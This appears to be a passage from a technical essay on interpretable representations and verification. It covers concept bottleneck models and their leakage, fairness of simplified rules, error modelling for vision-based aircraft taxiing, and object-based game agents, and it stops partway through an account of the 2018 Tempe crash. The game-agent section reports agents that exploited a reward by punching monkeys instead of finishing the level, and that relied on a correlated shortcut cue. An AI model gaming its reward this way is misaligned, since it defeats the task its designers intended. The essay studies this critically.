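Past observations can separate situations that look the same now. Suppose a robot has to turn left or right at each of two junctions that look identical to it. A staircase lies to the left at one and to the right at the other, so neither turn is safe at both. If the robot passes a red door on the way to one junction and a blue door on the way to the other, it can choose the safe turn by remembering the color of the last door.

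A cautious way to use memory is to keep track of every state in which the system could be:

1. Start with the set of all possible initial states.
2. After each action, replace each state in the set with all the states to which the action could have led.
3. Remove the states that the encoder would not map to the coarse input just received.

If the model of the environment is correct, the true state is always in the set. The policy then needs an action that is safe for every state in the set, which may be far smaller than the whole cell.

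The drawback is that the policy now has to choose an action for each set. With n states, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible nonempty sets, which is about a million for 20 states and 2.2 trillion for 41. Many systems will reach only a small fraction of these, but a designer can't rely on that without working out which ones. Many planners also track how probable each state is. This summary of the past, called a belief state, can take infinitely many values, so a designer who wants a finite list has to round it again.

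Remembering only the last few coarse inputs limits the cases to check, but there can still be many. If the thermostat with 41 possible readings used its last three, its table would grow from 41 rows to 68,921. Each remembered input multiplies the number of cases, just as an added sensor does.

Memory can't help if the two histories have looked the same throughout. The system then has to get new information, for instance by slowing down for a second look or asking a question. Li and Shen's theory allows for this, because an "action" can be a whole strategy that reacts to later observations. Their experiments covered only a single response, however, so they didn't count any better answer that asking for clarification might have led to.

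Memory can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues note that a remembered object or map entry can become outdated when the world changes unseen, and that a limited memory may lose an observation before it is needed. A robot that remembers an empty corridor may meet someone who has since walked into it. Tracking sets of states avoids this mistake if the second step allows for people walking in, but the set then grows at every step when the robot doesn't look. The survey reports experiments on recall in simulated tasks, but none that traces harm in a deployed system to an outdated memory.

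### When the merged situations are people

The same problem arises when the situations in a cell are applicants for a job, a loan or a college place. Blackwell's theorem implies that a coarser signal can't improve the best attainable decisions. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that, under certain assumptions, some more complex rule is both more accurate than a simple one and more favorable to a disadvantaged group.

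In their model, an institution ranks applicants and admits a fixed fraction. Its efficiency is the average quality of those admitted, and its equity is the share from the disadvantaged group. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells, as a short decision tree does. Each cell fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, and everyone in it gets the cell's average score. One of their examples is a college that stops reading application essays.

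As an invented example, suppose 200 applicants have the same grades, 100 from each group. Sixty from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group have strong essays, and only they would succeed at the college. The college admits 90 people.

| Rule | Would succeed | From the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and draw lots | 45% | 50% |
| Ignore essays and prefer the advantaged group | 60% | 0% |
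| Rank everyone by essay | 100% | 33% |
| Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then draw lots | 57% | 61% |

The last rule beats drawing lots on both measures. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple rule that merges applicants of different quality can be improved in this way. The improved rule is at least as good on both measures whatever fraction the institution admits, and strictly better on both for at least one fraction.

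Their other main result concerns the second row. A college that reads the essays gains nothing from knowing an applicant's group. If it ignores the essays, the group becomes a clue to what an applicant's essay says, and a college that cares only about success has a reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a real-world parallel in Agan and Starr's field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew where such laws took effect.

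The theorem doesn't imply that using more detail always makes a rule fairer. In the table, ranking everyone by essay doubles the success rate but lowers the disadvantaged group's share from 50% to 33%. The rule that improves both measures treats people with equally strong essays differently depending on their group, which the law may forbid. In some cases, an improvement also requires a lottery among applicants with identical features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow rules to use group membership partly because institutions may legally consider some disadvantages, such as living in a poor area.

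The proofs rest on several assumptions about the applicants:

- Group membership makes no difference to quality once all the features are known.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average quality by coincidence.
- The higher the quality, the larger the advantaged group's share, at every level.

The last assumption is the most demanding. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a lower average in the disadvantaged group is not enough. In their counterexample, the disadvantaged group averages 0.174 and the other group 0.1816. Disadvantaged applicants do better than the others both with and without a certain important feature, and their overall average is lower only because fewer of them have it. A rule that uses only this feature and group membership then can't be improved on both measures, and knowing the group helps the disadvantaged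 applicants.

Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* removes this assumption and keeps the other three. The proof covers yes-or-no classifiers that ignore group membership, and it measures fairness by errors instead of by the share admitted. Rejecting a good applicant from the disadvantaged group counts at least as much as rejecting one from the advantaged group, and the reverse holds for accepting bad applicants. Again, every such classifier that merges applicants with different chances of success has a more complex alternative that is more accurate and fairer. That alternative also uses group membership, so the legal objection remains.

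In practice, simplifying a predictor does not always affect fairness in the same way. *SoK* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) reviews an experiment that varied the number of features available to a classifier and measured fairness on artificial and real data. The results depended on how strongly group membership correlated with the other features and with the outcome, and on the researchers' measure of simplicity.

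## Concept bottleneck models and the information that slips past them

A designer can also decide in advance which distinctions an encoder should make, and name each one. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named properties, such as "hooked bill" or "bone spur", and then predicts its answer from that list. If the answer depends only on the list, a person can read what it is based on, and a checker only has to analyze the short step from the list to the answer. However, most of these models also pass on information that the named concepts don't contain.

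Researchers built early concept bottleneck models for recognizing faces and animals in 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design by resizing one layer of an existing network to have one neuron per concept and training each neuron to match its concept. The training images need concept labels as well as final labels, but the finished model needs only the image. Language models and game-playing agents can have similar layers, but most measurements come from image classifiers.

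Koh and colleagues write the model as f(g(x)), where g is the encoder that turns image x into concepts and f turns the concepts into a label. They compare three ways to train it:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the true concepts. In use, f then receives g's predictions, which it never saw in training.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
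- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. With λ = 0, this is an ordinary network.

A person can also correct a concept while the model is in use, which is called an intervention. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artifact, she can set that concept to "absent", and f computes a new answer.

### Results on birds and knee X-rays

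Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. The knee model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as how narrow the joint space is. The bird model picks one of 200 species using 112 yes/no concepts.

| Model | Knees: root-mean-square error | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
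| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee task, but it increased error on the bird task by a few percentage points. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, independent training gave the best results, because its predictor f had been trained on true concepts. But a joint knee model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true concepts, so its concept scores must have encoded something other than the concepts they were named after.

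In another experiment, each species appeared against its own type of background in training and a different type in testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Several species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the models were less likely to associate it with any one of them.

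The accuracy gap on birds has since closed. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) measured 77.6% accuracy for a standard bottleneck model and 77.4% for an unrestricted network. The bottleneck model's score is suspiciously high, because they gave it only 12 of the 27 groups of bird attributes, and a model that used only those groups should have done worse.

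### What a checker can analyze

The encoder g is still a large neural network, and nobody can specify exactly which patterns of pixels count as a bone spur. A checker therefore has no precise property of g to verify and can only measure how often g predicts concepts correctly on test images. The second step, f, is much easier to analyze.

A complete list is feasible for the knees. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) encodes the ten knee concepts as 40 yes/no labels, an average of four levels each. That allows at most 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and running them all would take about a second at a million runs a second. But Koh and colleagues' g outputs unrounded numbers, so a designer would first have to round them.

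The 112 bird concepts allow 2¹¹² combinations, or about 5 × 10³³. Many of these are impossible, because the 112 labels encode only 28 properties, such as wing color. If every bird had exactly one listed value for each property, there would be at most 4²⁸ combinations, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, which would still take about 2,300 years to check at a million per second. The encoder can also output combinations that no bird has.

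But a simple f doesn't require a list. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, f is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concepts. The difference between two species' scores is then also a weighted sum, and its lowest value is easy to find.

Suppose we want to prove that species A always scores higher than species B when "hooked bill" is on. That concept adds 4 to the difference, a constant adds 0.5, and the concepts that favor B subtract at most 3 in total. In the worst case for A, every concept that favors B is on and every concept that favors A, except the bill, is off. The difference is then 4 + 0.5 − 3 = 1.5, so A stays ahead in all 2¹¹¹ combinations of the other concepts. Repeating this for the other 198 species would show whether a hooked bill always leads to the answer A.

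This proof requires each concept to be 0 or 1. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, f receives unbounded raw scores, so the difference has no lowest value and the proof fails.

Even a perfect f can't make up for errors in g. In *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), models check images of Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. A board is valid if all 27 hold, so the correct rule is trivial to verify. But lowering the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell reduced the accuracy of the concept predictions from 97.5% to 92.3% and raised the share of boards with at least one wrongly predicted concept from 25% to 59%.

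The concepts were still useful for this task. The models could leave uncertain boards to a person, and Skirzyński and colleagues required 99% accuracy on the rest. At the higher resolution, the standard bottleneck model decided 80% of the boards itself, while an ordinary network decided only 3%.

### How information leaks through a concept

A yes/no concept carries at most 1 bit of information. A score from 0 to 1, rounded to two decimals, has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. If every score from 0.50 to 1.00 counts as "yes", two concepts that are both correctly "yes" can have 51 × 51 = 2,601 combinations of scores, more than enough to give each of 200 species its own combination. The encoder could therefore encode the species in the decimals, and f could use them to predict it, without any effect on measured concept accuracy.

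This is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of it using mutual information. I(A; B) is the average number of bits that knowing A provides about B. Let C be a true concept, Ĉ the model's version of it, and Y the label.

- Concept-task leakage means that I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). For example, the score for "red wing" reveals more about the species than the color of the wing does.
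- Inter-concept leakage means that I(Ĉ; C′) > I(C; C′) for some other concept C′. For example, the score for "red wing" reveals more about the shape of the bill than the color of the wing does.

Two groups found evidence of such problems within a year of Koh and colleagues' paper. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) trained models on the same bird and knee images and examined which parts of each image influenced each concept. The whole bird often influenced the scores for wing pattern or leg color. They concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. The same year, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that unrounded scores let f exploit information about the label and about other concepts. Sinha and Zhang (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that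 Mahinpei and colleagues found substantial leakage under joint training even when the concepts were explicitly decorrelated.

In 2026, Skirzyński and colleagues measured both forms on drawings of fictional robots that belong to one of two types. Because they generated the robots, they knew the true value of every concept. They compared the standard model with three variants. CEM represents each concept by a list of numbers, ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution, and ECBM learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together.

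| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM appears almost free of leakage, but only because it bypasses its concepts. Unless a person corrects a concept, it predicts the label directly from the image. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the prediction really passes through the concepts. (Each figure comes from a single training run.)

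### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, investigated why models do so well on the CUB bird photographs. They trained classifiers on the concepts that people had recorded for each photograph, without the images. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while bottleneck models often exceed 70%. That gap is too large to ignore, but 37.5% is not a strict limit. A single crowdworker labeled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes/no labels lose gradations that an image can show.

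Part of the explanation is that Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote, to reduce noise. These labels match what people saw in each photograph only about 82% of the time. A model that recognizes the species can predict every label correctly from the species alone, even if the bird's legs are hidden behind a branch. Concept accuracies of around 95% are therefore a warning sign, because a model that reported only what is visible would score about 82%.

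Saralajew and colleagues looked for a bypass by trying to predict the species from each model's concept scores alone, first unrounded and then rounded to yes or no.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | From its scores | From yes/no scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, labels per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM, labels per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Standard, labels per species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
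| CEM, labels per species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

When each photograph is labelled separately, CEM's accuracy is 15 points higher than its visible scores can explain. The extra information is in the lists of numbers behind the scores, which a person reading the scores never sees. In the standard model, almost no information bypasses the scores, but the scores contain far more information about the species than the true concepts do.

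Much of that extra information comes from looking at the whole image. Saralajew and colleagues built models that compute each concept score from a single small patch of the image. Accuracy in predicting species from these scores fell from 72% with the whole image to 43% with 33-by-33-pixel patches and 16% with 9-by-9-pixel patches. Smaller patches also made the concept scores less accurate. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but reduced concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

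Small patches didn't ensure that the model used the right part of the bird. When the labels were assigned per species, it often predicted concepts about the body, wings and tail from the head, which is the best clue to the species. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, CEM's score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. A reader would therefore still see a confident score for a wing concept when the wing was no longer visible.

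### When the list leaves something out

The robot experiment also shows what happens when the list lacks a concept that the task needs. A robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointed or flat, but the list named individual foot shapes instead of the general property "pointed". It included only the six shapes, out of ten, that occurred in the training data. For 40% of the test robots, all six foot concepts are therefore "no", whether the feet are pointed or flat.

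Correction can't supply a concept that isn't on the list, so even with every listed concept corrected, the standard model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. When the list contained the general property instead, the figures were 91% and 93%.

Leakage didn't solve the problem either. CEM's hidden numbers did contain the shape of the unfamiliar feet, and Skirzyński and colleagues could recover it with 99% accuracy by training a classifier on those robots. But CEM's own label predictor had learned only from familiar feet and made little use of the shape information. Even with perfect corrections, none of the four models did better on this list than an ordinary network, which reached 88%.

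### Is leakage a defect?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models have no real bottleneck. Training rewards each component for predicting its concept but does not penalize it for keeping other information. In the worst case, a single component could encode the whole image and still satisfy the training objective.

Researchers tested this by leaving certain properties out of the concept lists and checking whether the models kept them anyway. In a dataset of colored shapes, a standard model's components removed 18% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colors and 21% of the uncertainty about the orientation, beyond what the listed concepts revealed. The orientation had no bearing on the label. This extra information makes corrections unreliable, because replacing a component's value also erases whatever else it contained.

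Espinosa Zarlenga replies that concept lists are almost always incomplete. If the list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", a model that uses only the list can't reliably recognize reptiles. Good accuracy then requires some leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model still responds properly to corrections, and argues that this can be achieved by also training the model to predict the label when all its concepts have been corrected. On this view, the claim that leakage makes a model "uninterpretable" is too vague to test, and even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if the list is incomplete.

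The accuracy argument for allowing leakage is strong. Without leakage, the model gives the same answer for all images with the same concepts, so it gets some of them wrong if their correct labels differ. Adding the missing concept would fix this, but people may not know which one is missing, and labeling images for a new concept is expensive.

For checking, though, even benign leakage is a problem. A model without leakage may misidentify a reptile, but a proof about the concepts still covers its answer. If information leaks, two images with identical concepts can get different answers, perhaps because of the animal's scales or the background of the photograph, and the proof covers neither answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate safety concern but regards them as a general weakness of neural networks. That doesn't help a designer who chose the bottleneck to rule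 them out.

### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding each concept to yes or no before it reaches f limits it to 1 bit. Almudévar and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts yes/no concepts one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones.

They also propose a penalty on extra information. Each yes/no concept has a target value, +3 for "yes" and −3 for "no", and training penalizes the squared distance between the component's value and its target. A component that always hits its target contains nothing but the concept. These are the accuracies on the final task, with deliberately incomplete lists:

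| Model | Birds | Animals | CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | Colored shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 77.4% | 91.6% | 72.1% | 100% |
| Standard bottleneck | 77.6% | 91.1% | 73.8% | 100% |
| Yes/no concepts | 75.5% | 89.9% | 68.9% | 29.7% |
| Strong penalty | 73.5% | 88.7% | 70.5% | 30.1% |

Accuracy drops by a few points where the concepts are informative. In the last column, the task is to name the shape, and the listed concepts contain almost no information about it, so the standard model's perfect score there must have come almost entirely from leakage.

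Measures of leakage can omit the most important information. With a weak penalty, the measured leakage about floor and wall colors fell from 18% to 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly. Information about the shape, which the measure didn't cover, was evidently still getting through.

A penalty also reduces leakage only on average over the training data, while rounding limits it on every input. A checker therefore needs the rounding, though a penalty during training may reduce the accuracy lost to it. But rounding doesn't ensure that the concepts match their names. Eight yes/no answers are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and in Saralajew and colleagues' audit, the rounded scores of models trained with per-species labels still gave an accuracy of nearly 70%. An f that uses yes/no concepts can be verified completely even if its input "red wing" means "looks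 like a cardinal".

Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the missing information its own path, a side channel from the image to the label. They restrict this channel during training so that the model relies on the concepts where it can, and they fix in advance which concepts may influence which labels. In their clothing example, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all have the concept "tops", so the model needs the side channel to tell them apart. They report that the model matches unrestricted networks even when concepts are missing, and they propose a measure of how much the predictions depend on the side channel.

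Such a measure is useful for comparing models, but it does not guarantee anything about an individual prediction. A designer could get that guarantee by capping the side channel's effect. In the hooked-bill example, species A was ahead by at least 1.5, so the proof still holds if the side channel can change that difference by at most 1. Similarly, a capped side channel could determine whether the model predicts a T-shirt or a pullover, but it could not change either prediction to a bag, provided the concepts separate clothes from bags by a wide enough margin.

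### Concepts that a language model names

Labeling concepts by hand is expensive, so many recent systems have a language model write the list of concepts. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, then supplies the concept labels. These systems still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted networks. They also have what *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls the linearity problem.

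In many of these systems, both steps are linear. The image becomes a list of numbers v, a matrix W₁ turns v into concept scores, and a matrix W₂ turns the scores into labels. The result, W₂W₁v, is v multiplied by a single matrix, W₂W₁. If there are enough concepts, the model can therefore act as an ordinary linear classifier, whatever the concepts are called. For example, if v has 512 numbers and there are 512 independent concepts, the scores contain the same information as v in different coordinates.

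Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters and with terms from Roman law, and still got over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of photographs. They recommend putting a nonlinear layer between the image and the concepts, so that irrelevant concepts do reduce accuracy. They also train the model to imitate an unrestricted classifier, to recover some of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. The scores are still unrounded, so information could still leak in other ways.

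In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) reduce the number of concepts behind each decision by arranging the classes in a tree. At each branching point, the model uses a small set of concepts to choose the next branch, and the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. If the three choices that lead to a class have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the class gets about 0.68. Concepts on other branches have little influence. They report that the model is as accurate as a flat bottleneck with the same total number of concepts, and that it benefits less from random concepts. The tree also lets a person review one small decision at a time. It reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it, because the scores at each branching point still have decimals.

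Correcting a model's concepts is a practical way to test whether machine-made concepts match their names. Skirzyński and colleagues compared models trained on human concept labels with models trained on CLIP's labels, before and after replacing all the concept values for selected images with the true ones.

| Data | Source of concept labels | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
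| Skin lesions | CLIP | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Birds (25 species) | People | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| Birds (25 species) | CLIP | 84.8% | 44.5% |

The CLIP-based bird model was more than twice as accurate as the other one until someone told it the truth about the birds. (The bird results come from a single run.)

The results on the robots help explain this. The standard model relied on the exact values of its scores, which any correction destroys. With concepts written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, replacing those scores with the true values lowered the standard model's accuracy by 7.8 points on the robots concerned. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the scores with the standard model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. Accuracy again fell by 7.8 points, even though rounding changed none of the answers.

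Corrections from a language model can help much less than an expert's, even when the two are about equally accurate. On the human-chosen lists, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a simulated expert were each right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections and the language model's achieved 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correcting, whether a robot has knees, where it did no better than guessing.

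## Symbolic descriptions between sensors and decisions

A concept bottleneck usually describes a single image with a fixed set of properties. A robot or a car has to describe a changing scene, so designers often instead use a list of objects, each with attributes such as type, position and speed. An encoder turns the sensor data into this list, and a separate policy chooses an action using only the list.

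Suppose each object on a road has one of 4 types, 3 lanes, 5 distances and 3 directions of motion. That gives 180 possible descriptions, or 181 including "no object". A policy that sees three objects has 181³, or about 5.9 million, possible inputs, which take six seconds to run at a million a second. With ten objects there are about 4 × 10²², so designers who want a complete list may pass on only the nearest few. (The nearest objects aren't always the most dangerous. A fast truck may be farther away than three parked cars.)

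With such a list, researchers can prove that the car brakes whenever the description contains a pedestrian close ahead, but not that the description matches the road, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, just as nobody can define a bone spur that way. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* that it is hard to specify a lane by the brightness of pixels, but easy to say that the car must stay in it. Researchers therefore state the safety property for the whole system and treat the encoder as a component that makes errors, which they try to measure or bound.

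### Putting measured errors into a model

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analyzed an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The system's 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading. For the analysis, they sorted these estimates into five positions and three headings. The controller then has only 15 possible inputs, few enough to check by hand, and for each it goes straight, turns left or turns right.

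They replaced the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. To fill it, they ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images whose correct answers they knew and counted its readings. This is the part for headings:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

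At each step, the model draws a position reading and a heading reading from such tables, looks up the controller's action and moves the aircraft. A model checker then adds up the probabilities of all paths on which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees.

The risk over the first two steps can be worked out by hand. When the aircraft is on the center line and points straight ahead, the published probabilities imply that the controller gives the correct command 61% of the time, turns right 27% of the time and turns left 12%. After a wrong right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and points right. There the controller orders another right turn 3.7% of the time, mainly because TaxiNet classifies the position as central and the heading as left. In the model, that second turn exceeds the 35-degree limit. The risk after two decisions is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037,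 or 1%, and it grows with every further step.

That would be far too dangerous for a real aircraft, but the calculation also shows that the first error to fix is reading "right" as "left", because that is the mistake that can turn the aircraft too far. TaxiNet's overall accuracy on headings is 70%, and most of its mistakes are fairly harmless in this model.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that checks for patterns of neuron activity associated with large errors. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. About 82% of the images pass. The risk after two decisions falls from about 1% to 0.4% when calculated from the error rates for those images.

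The tables come from a finite sample, so they can miss rare errors. For example, TaxiNet never placed the aircraft right of the line in the 398 images taken from far to the left, but even if the true rate of that error were 0.75%, a sample of this size would contain no example 5% of the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the risk of failure, but left out every error that had not occurred in the data. The basic analysis handled a time horizon of 30 in less than 0.1 seconds, but the analysis with confidence intervals could not get past 4 in two hours.

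### When one error makes the next more likely

The model draws each reading independently, as if every frame showed a new scene. But real errors often persist, because the glare or shadow that caused one is still there in the next frame.

Suppose two encoders are each wrong in 1% of frames, and a car is in danger after three wrong frames in a row. If the first encoder's errors are independent, the probability that three given consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.01³ = 0.000001. If each of the second encoder's errors persists into the next frame with probability 0.9, that probability is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or 8,100 times higher. At ten frames a second, the first encoder produces a run of at least three wrong frames about once every 28 hours, and the second produces about 29 such runs an hour. Both encoders have the same error table because errors are counted one image at a time.

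The guard has the same problem, because a dirty lens could easily make ten images in a row fail the test. If each image had an independent 17.9% chance of failing, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about 3 in 100 million.

Later measurements of TaxiNet show how strongly its errors depend on a condition that changes slowly. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate counts for bright and dark images. These are the readings for an aircraft on the center line:

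| True heading and light | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, bright | 964 | 44 | 30 |
| Straight, dark | 499 | 621 | 14 |
| Right, bright | 3 | 1 | 258 |
| Right, dark | 188 | 23 | 84 |

The counts leave out images that TaxiNet placed off the center line. In the dark, TaxiNet classifies a straight heading as "left" more often than it classifies it correctly. The dangerous path above requires this mistake, followed by a right heading classified as "left". Both mistakes are rare in bright light and much more common in the dark, so a table that mixes the two conditions overestimates the risk by day and underestimates it at night.

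A designer can fix part of this by adding the lighting to the model's state, with a separate error table for each lighting condition. That works for causes that someone has thought of and recorded. Estimating how long other errors last requires recordings of whole runs, because shuffling the images removes that information.

An error table that is accurate for one airport can be wrong for a new one. After the proof, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore uses data from the deployment site to test whether the guarantee still holds there.

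### How much error the controller can tolerate

Hsieh and colleagues start from the controller instead. They first work out how wrong a reading can be before it leads to an unsafe action, and then measure how often the network stays within that limit. For a simulated car that has to keep to its lane, the method works like this:

1. Divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells.
2. In each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical reading from the true value. This captures systematic errors, such as always placing the car too far left.
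3. Compute the largest distance from that typical reading at which every reading still leads to an acceptable next state. This distance is the cell's tolerance.
4. Verify the controller's code under the assumption that readings stay within the tolerance.
5. Run the network on test images and count how many of its readings do.

The proof in step 4 doesn't depend on probabilities, so it holds even if an error lasts for an hour, as long as the error stays within the tolerance. However, nobody has proved that the network's errors stay within the tolerance, and step 5 only samples them.

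In the best cells, more than 90% of the readings were within the tolerance. The share within tolerance was higher with smaller cells and when testing used a single type of road. It was lowest where the car was already close to its ideal course. Hsieh and colleagues required that the car's deviation from that course never grow, and when the deviation is almost zero, nearly any misreading increases it slightly. They consider this harmless because the car is in the middle of its lane, but a complete proof would need a different requirement there. Tests on a robot that drives between rows of corn showed a similar pattern.

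Hsieh and colleagues warn that a 90% match doesn't mean the car is safe 90% of the time. A reading outside the tolerance may still lead to a safe action, and test images chosen evenly from a simulator may not resemble those on a real road.

Another approach keeps the real network in the proof and models the images. If a camera moves slightly to the left, the picture changes in a way we can predict from geometry. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) uses this to bound the images that a set of states can produce, and from them the states that the system can reach. The method doesn't require a definition of a lane or a pedestrian. It is sound for the image changes it models, but the proof doesn't cover other changes, such as an unexpected reflection.

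### Game agents that see objects

Even with a perfect encoder, a policy can use the list wrongly. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found an example in Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Their agents receive a list of objects with positions and sizes instead of the screen image, and fixed formulas add relations such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to play from these relations, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree that people can read.

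The tree for Pong showed that the agent positioned its paddle based on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle along with the ball, with a slight delay, so their vertical positions are more than 99% correlated. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent scored no better than random play.

Ordinary agents that learned from the screen failed in the same way. The usual diagnostic, a map of the parts of the image that influence the decision, had looked reassuring because it highlighted the ball and both paddles. It didn't show how the agents used each object.

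The researchers corrected the object-based agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. Deleting an object merges all situations that differ only in that object, which is acceptable here because there is a good shot that works wherever the opponent stands.

Limiting the agents to a list of objects did not lower their scores. The guided agents in this table had unnecessary information removed, and some also received extra rewards:

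| Game | Objects, unguided | Objects, guided | Screen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 838 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

The screen-based agents were a fairly weak comparison. On an older version of the games, the same training method scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo. The object-based agents also had an unusual advantage, because their object lists came from the game's memory and had almost no errors. To test imperfect perception, the researchers hid each object 5% of the time and shifted positions by a few pixels. Agents with neural-network policies learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo, which is encouraging,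 but random noise is easier to cope with than an encoder that misses the same object for several seconds.

A readable list can't correct a badly chosen reward either. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The unguided agents punched monkeys, and they completed the level only after Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving toward the young kangaroo. The list can also lack important information. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent has to find its way through a maze, but a list of objects doesn't describe the walls.

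### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The official investigation, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the system sorted objects into categories and what it did with them. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

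The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of objects in that category and the object's earlier positions. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

Whenever the category changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but the category kept changing:

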